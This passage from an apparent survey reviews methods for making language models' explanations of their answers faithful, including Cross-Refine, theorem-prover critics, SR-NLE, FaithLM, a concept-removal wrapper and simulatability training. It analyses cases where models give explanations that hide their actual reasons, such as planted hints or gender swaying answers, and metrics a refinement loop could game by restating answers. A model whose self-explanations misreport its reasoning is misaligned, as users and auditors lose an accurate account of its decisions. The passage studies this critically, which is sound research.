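Another measurement in the paper suggests a different problem, which is that the generators in the four failing pairs did not follow the advice, good or bad. The researchers compared the meaning of each final explanation with that of the draft and of the suggestion, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. In the failing pairs, neither similarity was above 0.51. In the other five combinations, the final text matched the suggestion at 0.78 or higher. The generators in the failing pairs may have lost track of the question in a long prompt. When choosing items for their user study,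 Wang and colleagues filtered out cases where a model explained one of the examples in its prompt instead of the actual question.

On the German version of HealthFC, Mixtral wrote only 39% of its Self-Refine explanations in German, although the prompt asked for German. The share was 86% with Cross-Refine when Mixtral filled both roles.

### Does the feedback or the suggestion help?

To separate the two forms of advice, Wang and colleagues removed one at a time, with Qwen2 in both roles on e-SNLI.

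| Advice given | BLEURT | BARTScore | TIGERScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and suggestion | −0.97 | −3.33 | −4.33 |
| Feedback only | −0.72 | −3.11 | −4.86 |
| Suggestion only | −0.84 | −3.35 | −4.67 |

They conclude that the feedback and the suggestion contribute significantly and equally. The numbers don't support this well. The paper marks the change in BLEURT from −0.97 to −0.72 as a drop, but −0.72 is higher and therefore better. So removing the suggestion improved two of the three metrics, and removing the feedback improved one and left another almost unchanged. Only TIGERScore clearly favours giving both.

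The critic's suggestion affects the wording of the final explanation. In 22 of 27 comparisons, the final explanation was closer in meaning to the suggestion than to the generator's own draft. With Qwen2 in both roles on e-SNLI, its similarity was 0.85 to the suggestion and 0.45 to the draft. This matters for faithfulness because an explanation closer to the suggestion gives more of the critic's argument, which may not be the generator's reason.

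### What the user study asked

Wang and colleagues also had people rate explanations from eight systems on ECQA and HealthFC, with 10 items per dataset for each system. They recruited 32 native English speakers, with a different pair rating each system on each dataset. A difference in ratings between two systems could therefore come from the raters rather than the explanations. Agreement within pairs was modest, at 0.45 on ECQA and 0.39 on HealthFC, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The filter also removed explanations that were very short, very long, repetitive or off topic, so the raters did not see some of the worst failures.

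The study's scale for "perceived faithfulness" measures whether an explanation is true, not whether it seems to match the model's reasoning. Raters had to judge whether the reasoning "exhibits hallucination and if it includes any misinformation", and mark it as faithful or unfaithful. The polished but unfaithful explanation in the stick example would therefore pass. The wording of the coherence scale comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because raters judge whether the reasoning reflects "the reasons behind the user's preference". But that phrase comes from a study of recommender systems, and these tasks have no user with a preference.

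The scale has further problems as a measure of truth. The averages for perceived faithfulness are all multiples of 0.25. Twenty yes-or-no ratings per system could produce steps of 0.05, so the averages may be based on fewer separate judgements than the design implies. Raters also gave slightly higher marks on the medical questions than on the everyday ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people without medical knowledge trusted explanations that only seemed plausible.

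The coherence ratings are the most favourable result for Cross-Refine. On ECQA, Llama3 averaged 2.80 out of 5 with Self-Refine and 4.05 when it filled both roles in Cross-Refine. Perceived faithfulness also rose, from 0.50 to 1.00. On HealthFC, however, Qwen2 with Llama3 as critic got 4.20 for coherence but only 0.25 for perceived faithfulness, the lowest value in the study. With so few raters, this could be due to chance, but they found the explanations clear and sensible while judging most of them to be misinformed.

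### When the critic changes the answer

The paper's opening example is the question "Where would you borrow coffee if you do not have any?" The generator picked "convenience store" and wrote an explanation for it. The critic objected that the generator had misunderstood what borrowing means, and the generator then changed both its answer and its explanation.

The criticism improved the answer, but the revised text doesn't explain the model's first decision, "convenience store". A faithful explanation might have been that the model associates coffee with shops and ignored the word "borrow". Though unflattering, that explanation would be informative because it would warn users that the model may make the same mistake with sugar or milk. The critic's objection hints at such a reason, but the final explanation doesn't include it.

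The new explanation might still be faithful to the new answer. But the generator changed its answer after receiving the critic's comments, so the comments are a likely cause of the change, much like a planted hint, and a faithful explanation would mention them. The final texts that Wang and colleagues print give the argument without mentioning the comments.

Other examples resemble the coffee question. In one from e-SNLI, three firefighters come out of a subway station in the first sentence and put out a fire inside it in the second. The draft claimed that the first sentence implies the second. After criticism, the final version said that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. In another example, Self-Refine answered the question "What grows well in the sun?" with "universe", because the sun is a star and stars are in the universe. Cross-Refine answered "plants" and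 described photosynthesis. Cross-Refine's explanation is obviously better, but it explains a different answer, and Self-Refine's absurd explanation may accurately describe how it arrived at "universe".

This also affects the BLEURT and BARTScore results, which compare the model's explanations with human-written ones that justify the correct answer. If the critic's feedback leads the generator to correct a wrong answer, the new explanation will tend to resemble the human one more closely, and the score will rise because the answer improved. Wang and colleagues do not report separate results for items where the answer stayed the same. Holding the answer constant avoids the problem. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* does this by giving the model its chosen answer and asking it to revise only the explanation.

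### Theorem provers as critics

A language model acting as critic can be wrong about what is wrong. A theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, doesn't have this weakness once the assumptions are in formal logic. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system called Explanation-Refiner around one. They call an explanation valid if

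premise + explanation ⊨ hypothesis,

where ⊨ means that whenever everything on the left is true, the right side must be true as well.

Suppose the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation is "A violin is an instrument." A language model first translates all three into the formal language of Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant. The explanation becomes an axiom, a statement the proof may assume:

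∀x. Violin(x) → Instrument(x).

The premise becomes a description of an event, with the woman as the one who plays and the violin as the thing played. If the translation contains syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, Isabelle reports them and the language model corrects them. The model then sketches a proof in ordinary language and turns it into formal steps. Here the proof uses the axiom to derive "a woman is playing an instrument" from "a woman is playing a violin", and Isabelle accepts it.

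If a step fails, the system extracts the first error and finds the sentences of the explanation that the step relied on. It discards sentences that the proof doesn't need, then sends the failed step to the language model for a revision of the explanation. The loop runs for at most ten rounds. In a later example, the premise has a man and a woman sitting on a park bench, the hypothesis is "People outside", and the explanation says that the man and woman are at the park. The proof fails because nothing states that men and women are people or that being at a park means being outside. The feedback shows the language model exactly where the gap is, which is the help that Tyen and colleagues found models need.

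Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved the translation and the feedback in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. Their successor, Faithful-Refiner, analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it. It also checks whether words like "all" and "some" fit real-world knowledge, and tests the axioms for contradictions by trying to prove "False" from them, since anything follows from contradictory axioms. Both papers used 100 items from each of three datasets. Explanations usually have one sentence in e-SNLI, about two for the science questions in QASC and up to 16 for those in WorldTree. The table shows the share of valid explanations before and after refinement.

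| System | Language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, 2024 tests | GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, 2025 tests | GPT-4o | 31% → 71% | 4% → 26% | 2% → 13% |
| Explanation-Refiner, 2025 tests | DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner | GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

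Precise criticism accounts for many of these large gains. When Quan and colleagues told GPT-4o only whether the proof had succeeded, without the details of the failed step, the final rate on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

*PEIRCE* (2025) packages the loop as a reusable framework that can stop refining as soon as a checker such as Isabelle finds a proof. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) extend the same approach in *Decompose-and-Formalise* by keeping better track of who does what in the translated sentences. Across five language models, they report verification rates 21.6% to 48.9% higher than the previous best method, with fewer rounds of refinement.

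The prover checks a translation of the explanation into logic, so these rates also depend on how well the language model translates. In the 2024 experiments, Llama2-70b ended with 7% valid explanations on e-SNLI. When Quan and colleagues used GPT-4 for the translation and Llama2 for the rest, the figure was 65%. A low rate before refinement may therefore reflect bad translations rather than bad explanations. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which applies a similar method to players in a word game, takes a majority vote over several verification attempts instead of relying on one.

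Mistranslation can also help an explanation pass. If the model translates a sentence about some animals as a claim about all animals, the proof may succeed on a false assumption, and Isabelle cannot detect the error. Removing Faithful-Refiner's check for such errors raised DeepSeek-V3's final validity rate on QASC from 90% to 93%. But when the researchers inspected a sample of translations by hand, they found that errors of this kind had risen by 10 percentage points, to 35%.

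In the title of the 2025 paper, "faithful" also means that the formula preserves the meaning of the sentence. The researchers measure this by translating the formulas back into English and comparing them with the original sentences. The average similarity on e-SNLI was 0.79 for Faithful-Refiner and 0.67 for its predecessor, but neither score measures faithfulness to a model's reasons for an answer.

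The refined explanations seem to be good arguments. In a human evaluation of the 2024 system, all the refined explanations for e-SNLI and WorldTree agreed with common knowledge, and only about 2% of those for QASC contained a false claim. One such claim was that tetrapods are defined as having four limbs, which is wrong because snakes are tetrapods. Few explanations were valid merely because they restated the premise and hypothesis.

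### Why a valid argument need not be the model's reason

The definition of validity refers to a premise, an explanation and a hypothesis, but not to a model. These experiments also have no model decision to explain, because Explanation-Refiner starts from explanations that human annotators wrote for correct answers and uses the language model to translate and repair them. The results show that a prover can help complete a human argument, but they don't test whether it can help a model report why it answered as it did.

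Suppose someone applied the method to a model's own explanation, and the model had accepted the hypothesis about the instrument because both sentences contain "woman" and "playing". The faithful explanation would be "The two sentences share some words." Sentences that share words often contradict each other, so this explanation would not yield a valid proof. The prover would reject it, and the language model would revise it until it produced something like "A violin is an instrument." Even with every component working as designed, the loop would have replaced the model's actual reason with one it had not used.

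The same would happen whenever a model answers for a bad reason. "The user seems to prefer option C" is not a valid argument for option C, even if it accurately describes why the model chose it. When the answer is wrong, any valid argument for it contains at least one false statement, so a critic that requires both truth and validity will reject every explanation. Users most need a faithful explanation when the model's reason is bad or its answer is wrong.

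On easy questions, a capable model may well use the obvious argument, in which case the valid explanation is also faithful. But many valid arguments can support the same answer, and the prover accepts all of them. Finding out which one the model used, if any, requires testing the model itself.

### Critics that check a text against attribution scores

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) give their critic information from the model being explained. That model is a conventional predictor, not a language model, and it works on tables of data, for example about students. The SHAP method assigns each feature in the table a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Most people find these numbers hard to interpret, so a language model, the Narrator, turns them into a short text about the four most important features.

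A second component, the Faithful Evaluator, uses a language model to extract each feature's importance rank, direction of influence, and value from the text. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. In one example, the Narrator wrote that a student goes out five times when the table listed four, reversed the direction of another feature's influence, and swapped the ranks of two features. An optional Faithful Critic turns the list of mismatches into instructions, such as moving a sentence or changing "positive" to "negative". An optional Coherence Agent suggests improvements to the writing. The Narrator then revises the text, and the loop ends when the evaluator finds no errors or the system reaches the maximum number of rounds.

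He and Martens tested five designs with five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on five datasets. The best result came from Claude with the Basic Design, which reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% after three rounds. They report that the Basic Design and the two designs that add a Faithful Critic improved faithfulness with all five models. They do not report this for the two "Coherent" designs, which suggests that asking for smoother writing can interfere with accuracy.

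"Faithfulness" here means that the narrative agrees with the SHAP table. He and Martens explicitly assume that the SHAP values are fully faithful to the predictor. If they are, fixing a reversed sign makes the text a more accurate account of the prediction, which neither Cross-Refine nor a theorem prover can guarantee. If a SHAP value is wrong, the critic will make the Narrator repeat the error and will mark a correct narrative as wrong.

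The comparison also covers only rank, direction and value. A narrative might add that frequent outings lower a student's grade because they leave less time to study. SHAP gives the size and direction of an influence but not the reason for it, so the evaluator could not check that explanation against the table.

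## Can feedback drawn from the model's own behaviour make its explanations more faithful?

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no table of SHAP values to check the explanation against. Three methods instead get feedback from the model itself, without changing its weights. SR-NLE lists the words that seem to have mattered most to the answer. FaithLM contradicts an explanation and checks whether the answer changes. The removal wrapper deletes the parts of the question that the explanation does not credit for the answer, then asks the model again.

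### How SR-NLE works

Yingming Wang and Pepa Atanasova introduced SR-NLE in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. A single model (M) plays every role:

1. The model answers the question: answer = M(question).
2. It explains the answer: draft = M(question, answer).
3. It receives feedback, either its own comments on the draft or a list of important words.
4. It revises the explanation: revision = M(question, answer, draft, feedback).

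The last two steps repeat for up to three rounds, and the answer stays fixed throughout.

Wang and Atanasova argue that the model is the best judge of its own explanations because only it has access to its internal reasoning. In practice that access may be limited. The explanation prompt repeats the question and states which option the model chose, so another model could write an explanation from the same prompt.

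For free-text feedback, the model is prompted to say whether the draft accurately reflects its actual reasoning, what is missing or wrong, and what to change. Important-word feedback gives the model the five words in the question that mattered most to its answer. In the stick example, these might be "empty-handed", "stick", "holds", "walking" and "adult". The model is told to "integrate the important words naturally and fluently" and to keep the explanation about as long as before.

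### Where the important words come from

The simplest way to get the list is to ask the model to rank the words itself. The other two ways calculate the ranking from what happens inside the model as it produces the answer. They estimate how much each token of the question (a word or part of a word) influenced each token of the answer, then add up the estimates:

score of a word = sum of |influence of question token i on answer token j|,

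over all tokens i in the word and all tokens j in the answer. If the model splits "empty-handed" into two tokens with influences of 0.3 and −0.2 on a one-token answer, the word scores 0.5. Taking absolute values prevents the two influences from cancelling out. But it also means that the list doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the answer.

One estimate of influence uses attention. When a language model generates a token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens and draws more information from those with larger weights. Units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Wang and Atanasova take the weights from the model's last layer and average them over that layer's heads.

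The other estimate, integrated gradients, compares the question with a neutral baseline, here made from the marker that ends a text. The method moves from the baseline to the real question in 500 or 1,000 small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each token. The influence of a token is then approximately

(token's representation − baseline's representation) × average gradient over the steps,

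added up over all the numbers in the representation. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that attention weights may not reflect a word's real importance, and that integrated gradients are sensitive to the choice of baseline.

SR-NLE creates the list once, from the question and the answer, without using the draft. The model therefore gets the same list in every round and must itself identify which listed words are missing from its draft.

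### What three rounds of refinement changed

Wang and Atanasova tested Falcon3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions each from ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI and ran the counterfactual test with 20 insertions per question. The table shows the unfaithfulness rate (the share of changed answers whose explanation omits the inserted word), averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

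| Feedback | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 54.81% | 50.64% | 48.57% | 47.58% |
| Words ranked by the model | 54.81% | 39.01% | 37.47% | 37.23% |
| Words from integrated gradients | 54.81% | 38.80% | 36.84% | 36.30% |
| Words from attention | 54.81% | 38.48% | 36.58% | 36.02% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, which accounted for 16.3 of the 18.8 percentage points with attention-based words. Later rounds sometimes made explanations less faithful. When Falcon ranked the words itself on e-SNLI, its unfaithfulness rate fell from 22.4% to 18.9% in the first round but had risen to 22.0% after the third.

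The gain also varied a lot between models. On ECQA, attention-based words halved Qwen's rate, from 52.7% to 26.3%, but lowered Mistral's only from 47.0% to 42.0%.

For comparison, Wang and Atanasova tried self-consistency, in which the model writes 20 explanations and a program keeps the one closest to their average meaning. This lowered the rate to 49.74%. Without any criticism, it achieved about 70% of the reduction from three rounds of free-text feedback, and the word lists achieved a much larger reduction than either. Asking these models to criticize their own explanations in free text evidently adds little, which fits the earlier finding that models have trouble spotting their own reasoning errors.

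### Are the explanations more faithful, or do they just mention more?

SR-NLE's feedback can lead the model to include the same word used to score its explanation. In the test, researchers insert a word into the question and check whether the explanation contains it. SR-NLE draws up its list from the altered question, so the list can include the inserted word. If that word is "blue" and it is on the list, SR-NLE prompts the model to work "blue" into its explanation.

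This is only partly circular, because the list has to pick out "blue" from all the other words, and it may do so because "blue" changed the answer. But the lists may include inserted words just as often when those words don't change the answer. If so, the gain would come from the same loophole that lets a model pass the test by repeating its whole input.

The effect of list length adds to this concern. Wang and Atanasova varied the list from one word to nine and found that the unfaithfulness rate fell as each kind of list grew, most steeply up to five words. By the methods' own estimates, the top five words account for 70% to 80% of the total influence, so the sixth to ninth words matter much less. Listing them still improves the score because the test doesn't penalise needless mentions. The two sentences in the stick example have only eight distinct content words, so a nine-word list could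 include them all.

It also made little difference where the list came from. Words ranked by the model itself gave almost the same result as words calculated from its internal workings (37.2% against 36.0%). Wang and Atanasova take this as evidence that models can identify what was important to their answers. That is possible, but any list of conspicuous words might do nearly as well. The experiments did not test this by giving the model random words from the question or a list ranked by a different model.

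Wang and Atanasova conclude that the word lists direct the model to relevant content and do not just make it write more. Explanations got longer and unfaithfulness fell with each round under every kind of feedback, so length alone could have explained the improvement. But free-text feedback produced much longer explanations with only a modest gain, whereas the word lists achieved lower rates of unfaithfulness with less added text.

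This shows that length alone doesn't explain the gain, but not that the model became more selective. A model required to include five particular words will fit more of the question into each sentence than one elaborating an argument. Cheah and colleagues' overlap ratio, which measures how much of an explanation repeats the prompt, would be a more relevant check than length.

Wang and Atanasova scored SR-NLE only on altered questions where the insertion changed the answer, which were 2% to 15% of the 20,000 for each combination of model and dataset. To settle the matter, one would also have to score it on a sample of the others and calculate Phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation.

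Qwen's results on e-SNLI show how much the assessment of refinement depends on the missing cases, the insertions that did not change the answer. The first explanations mentioned 57.1% of the 3,058 insertions that changed the answer, and the explanations revised with attention-based words mentioned 80.9%. The unfaithfulness rate after revision is therefore 19.1%, however often the explanations mention the other insertions. Suppose the first explanations also mentioned 40% of the insertions that did not change the answer, giving a Phi-CCT of 0.12. If refinement raised that 40% only to 45%, Phi-CCT would rise to 0.26, a real improvement. If refinement raised it to 75%, Phi-CCT would fall to 0.05, and the revised explanations would be less informative than the first ones.

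Since Phi-CCT can favour short explanations, F-AUROC would be a useful second measure. It requires explanations of several lengths, and lists of one to nine words would easily provide them.

Even a good result on these measures would only show that the explanation mentions the right words. If the model in the stick example merely associates "empty-handed" with contradictions, a perfect attribution method would rank that word first. The draft "Someone who is holding a stick is not empty-handed" already contains it, so the feedback would not correct the wrong reason.

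### FaithLM and the contrary-hint score

The reason for an answer may also be a fact that isn't in the question, which a list of words from the question cannot supply. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test the content of the explanation instead. They state the opposite of the explanation, give that statement to the model as a hint, and check whether the answer changes. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), expresses this as

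contrary-hint score = f(question) − f(question with contrary hint),

where f is the model's output, for example how strongly it favours its original answer.

In one example, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A second language model writes the opposite, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the researchers put this sentence before the question. The first model now answers "yes", so the explanation counts as faithful.

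FaithLM uses this score to refine explanations. In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 explains the answers of a smaller model, Vicuna-7B or Phi-2. FaithLM gives the explaining model its earlier explanations with their scores and prompts it to write one that scores higher. The loop ends when a contrary hint changes the smaller model's answer, or after a fixed number of steps.

A second loop refines the prompt that asks for the explanation. It scores each candidate prompt by averaging the scores of the explanations that prompt produces on a sample of questions, then has the explaining model propose a better prompt.

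The 2024 version reports that explanations refined over 20 steps scored much higher than single-pass explanations on ECQA, on a reading task and on a set of questions about cause and effect. The refined explanations were also more often similar to human-written ones. In the 2026 version, Chuang and colleagues report that FaithLM consistently raises the contrary-hint score and brings explanations closer to human ones. They also give a theoretical argument that the score is a sound estimate of faithfulness.

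The score directly measures how the model responds to a hint, which may differ from how it reached its first answer. A model that had memorized "no" as the answer to the magnet question might still switch to "yes" after reading that similar poles attract. Its explanation would then get a high score even though the model hadn't used the stated law to reach its first answer. Conversely, a model might use the law but rely on it so strongly that a false hint doesn't change its answer, and a faithful explanation would get a low score.

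An explanation can also score well by restating the answer. For example, the opposite of "Two positive poles cannot pull each other closer" is "Two positive poles can pull each other closer", which implies the answer "yes". The original explanation gives no reason, but it would probably score higher than an informative one because its opposite is a more direct instruction to the model. The loop might therefore drift toward explanations that restate the answer, although the published results don't show whether it did.

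### Reporting the score that the loop optimizes

FaithLM's main results use the same score that the loop is designed to raise. In the 2024 version, that score is the share of answers that change after a contrary hint, and the loop stops once the answer changes. Each question therefore gets up to 20 attempts and counts as a success if any one of them changes the answer.

Repeated attempts alone could produce much of a rise. If every explanation had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

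1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A rising curve does not show that the explaining model learned from the earlier scores, although real attempts are not independent and it may well have learned something. A fairer baseline would be the best of 20 explanations written without seeing any scores.

The results for refined prompts are better evidence, because the 2024 version tested them on questions that the prompt search had not used. Prompts refined on ECQA also raised the score on another set of commonsense questions, and those refined on the cause-and-effect questions raised it on a related dataset. Repeated attempts at the same question therefore can't fully account for the gains. The refined prompts could still be raising the score by encouraging explanations that restate the answer, because the scoring method is the same.

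Similarity to human explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) would be more useful, since an explanation that only restates one answer does little to help a reader predict the model's other answers.

### Changing the answer to fit the explanation

SR-NLE and FaithLM keep the answer and revise the explanation, while the removal wrapper from Luo and colleagues (September 2026) does the reverse. It targets incompleteness rather than unsoundness. They call a concept hidden if it affects the answer but gets no credit in the explanation.

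The wrapper uses a second language model as an assistant and works in four steps:

1. The assistant lists the concepts in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains, and the assistant marks which concepts the explanation credits.
3. The assistant deletes the uncredited concepts from the question.
4. The main model answers and explains the shortened question without seeing its first response. The user gets this second response.

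In the nurse-hiring example, the wrapper would delete the candidates' genders, which the explanations never gave as a reason, so the model could no longer prefer the woman for her gender. Luo and colleagues argue that removing the influence of hidden concepts is better than getting the model to disclose it, because such concepts often shouldn't influence a decision anyway.

The first test of the wrapper used multiple-choice questions in which a planted hint had changed the model's answer. The second column gives the results for an instruction to ignore the user's opinion.

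| Measure and model | No treatment | Instruction | Removal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal concept faithfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Causal concept faithfulness, Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| NSG, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| NSG, Gemma-4-12B | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

On a third measure, hint verbalization, the wrapper scores a perfect 1 by construction. Suppose a hint sways 100 answers and the explanations mention it in 20 of them, for a score of about 0.2. The wrapper deletes the hint from the other 80 questions, and the model goes back to the answers it gives without a hint. Those 80 cases no longer count as swayed by the hint, so the score becomes 20 out of 20, even though the model mentions hints no more often than before.

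The proof assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input and that the assistant makes no mistakes.

The rise in causal concept faithfulness, the correlation between a concept's effect and the credit the explanation gives it, is also partly automatic. In the hint experiment, each question has only two concepts, the question itself and the hint. Deleting an uncredited hint leaves it with no effect and no credit, so its effect and credit match perfectly.

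The NSG results are more independent of the wrapper, which does not directly control whether a reader can predict the model's answers. They improved on both models, as the explanations went from misleading the predictor to helping it a little. However, the uncertainty intervals are wide, and with the wrapper both extend down to zero.

### Results on questions about social bias

The second test used BBQ, a set of questions designed to bring out social biases. In one question, two women are on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and is taking notes, while the other has blonde hair and is confidently answering questions. The model has to say which woman knew the material, or that it cannot tell. These questions contain no planted hint, so the wrapper has to find the hidden concepts itself.

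The table compares the untreated model, the wrapper, and the wrapper combined with modular prompting. In modular prompting, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each without seeing the rest, and builds its final answer from the results.

| Measure and model | No treatment | Removal wrapper | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal concept faithfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
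| Causal concept faithfulness, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Causal concept faithfulness, Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| NSG, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.130 |
| NSG, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.180 |
| NSG, Gemma-4-12B | 0.102 | 0.134 | 0.066 |

These gains are much smaller than those with planted hints. Only the combination on Qwen3.5-9B, with an NSG of 0.130, has an uncertainty interval that does not overlap the untreated model's. The wrapper alone hardly changed NSG on any of the three models.

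The results are more favourable when measured by the number of hidden concepts. The wrapper reduced this number from 12 to 6 on Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 on Gemma-4-12B, but the number rose from 15 to 16 on Qwen3.5-9B.

Luo and colleagues trace the failure to inconsistent explanations. If a model credits a concept in a share EE of its explanations, two of its explanations will disagree about that concept with probability

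2 × EE × (1 − EE).

A concept that gets credit 90% of the time thus produces disagreement in 18% of pairs. Averaged over all concepts, the disagreement rate was 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.2% for Gemma-4-12B. When explanations vary, the wrapper deletes different things each time it runs. The model then answers questions that have been shortened in different ways, and these differences create new hidden influences. The combination reduced the count on Qwen3.5-9B from 15 to 6, which Luo and colleagues attribute to modular prompting being less sensitive to such differences.

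The wrapper also does not correct unsound explanations. If an explanation credits a concept that had no effect, that concept stays in the question, and the next explanation may credit it again.

### What deletion can cost

Luo and colleagues do not report whether the wrapper makes answers more or less accurate. Removing planted hints probably reduces accuracy very little, since they point to a random option and contain no useful information. The loss could be larger when the explanation leaves out something that ought to affect the answer, such as the patient's mental state in the medical case that Matton and colleagues describe. The wrapper would delete that information and have the model answer without it.

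Deleting information can also make a model less cautious. In the bake-sale question, the wrapper would delete the men's wealth, which GPT-4o never gave as a reason in its explanations. Without it, GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help as incompetent instead of saying that it could not tell. The new explanation might be more complete, but the accusation would rest on very little evidence.

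Whether the wrapper helps therefore depends on what the explanation is for. An employer who wants hiring decisions that don't depend on gender may want the second answer. An auditor who wants to know whether the model favours women for nursing jobs learns less from it, because the second explanation describes a decision made without information about gender. The auditor would do better to compare the two answers. If they differ consistently over repeated runs, one or more of the deleted concepts probably influenced the first answer, and restoring them one at a time could show which.

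## What do generators learn when they are trained with critics?

SR-NLE, FaithLM and the removal wrapper never change the model's weights, so they start over with every question. Training the generator on a critic's verdicts should improve its first drafts, and users may then no longer need the critic. What the generator learns depends on what the critic checks, which might be whether the answer is correct, how good the argument is, or whether the text helps someone predict the generator's own answer.

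### A game between an explaining model and a simulator

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained two small language models together. The task model answers questions and explains its answers. The simulator reads the question and the explanation and predicts the task model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

A simulator can succeed simply because the explanation gives away the answer, which is called label leakage. For a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" reveals the answer "exhaustion" even to a reader who hasn't seen the question. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since about 85% of human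 explanations leak on the commonsense questions of CoS-E and about 97% on e-SNLI. But leakage makes the simulator's accuracy hard to interpret. With one model's explanations, the simulator was right 99.97% of the time on e-SNLI, but nearly any text that named the label would have done as well.

Their leakage-adjusted score, LAS, first measures what each explanation adds:

effect = (1 if the simulator is right with question and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right with the question alone, otherwise 0).

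It then averages the effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gives both averages equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average effect when leaking + average effect when not leaking).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. For those 80, the simulator is right 60 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, an average effect of 0.25. For the other 20, it is right 12 times without the explanation and 10 times with it, an average effect of −0.10. Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 90%, which looks like a large benefit. But LAS, the unweighted mean of the two effects, is only 0.075 because the explanations that don't leak are slightly misleading.

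LAS is a test score, and its counts of right and wrong predictions can't directly train a network. For training, Hase and colleagues used probabilities:

reward = α × p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation).

The first term rises when the simulator predicts the answer with confidence, and the second penalizes leakage. With α = ½, an explanation that restates the answer might give a probability of 0.99 with or without the question, and so earn a reward of zero. An explanation that gives 0.90 with the question but only 0.40 without it earns 0.25. The task model also keeps learning from correct labels and human-written explanations, while the simulator learns to predict the task model's answers.

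The researchers tried two ways of giving the task model feedback from the simulator. One approximates the gradient through the words of the explanation, and the other uses reinforcement learning. They also compared a task model that generates explanations from the question alone with one that is given its own answer first. The table gives LAS in percentage points.

| Dataset and explanation | Before the game | Approximate gradient | Reinforcement learning |
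|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, from question alone | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| e-SNLI, after seeing the answer | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| CoS-E, from question alone | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| CoS-E, after seeing the answer | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

Human explanations scored 4.31 on e-SNLI and 14.73 on CoS-E. Of the four changes with the approximate gradient, only the one in the first row is statistically significant, and even there the explanations still mislead the simulator on balance. Reinforcement learning was unstable, so its results are weak evidence. The game taught the task model to reveal its answer less often. On CoS-E, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for the model that saw its answer first. This changed how the model writes but did not reliably increase what the simulator could learn from the text.

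When three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but the effects of individual explanations on them and on the model correlated less (0.29). Leakage was the best predictor of crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality, which didn't correlate with LAS. A critic built from such ratings would probably have trained the task model to give away its answer more often, which the game discouraged.

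The simulator in this game at least predicts the task model's own answers rather than the correct ones. If the model chooses a wrong option, an explanation that supports the right one will mislead the simulator and lower the reward. Most later systems lack this feature.

### REFINER and the correction of constructed errors

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) gave their critic the narrower job of finding errors in intermediate steps. In arithmetic word problems, these steps are equations. The researchers automatically introduced errors into correct equations by changing a number or by swapping or removing an operator. Because they knew what each error was, they could pair each incorrect equation with accurate feedback, such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". A small model with 220 million parameters learned to produce this feedback.

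During training, an oracle that knows the correct equation comments on the generator's attempts, and the generator learns to write the correct equation given the question, its failed attempt and the comment. The critic is trained separately and takes over from the oracle only when the system is in use, so the generator never gets a reward for satisfying the critic. It learns to imitate correct steps and to use comments.

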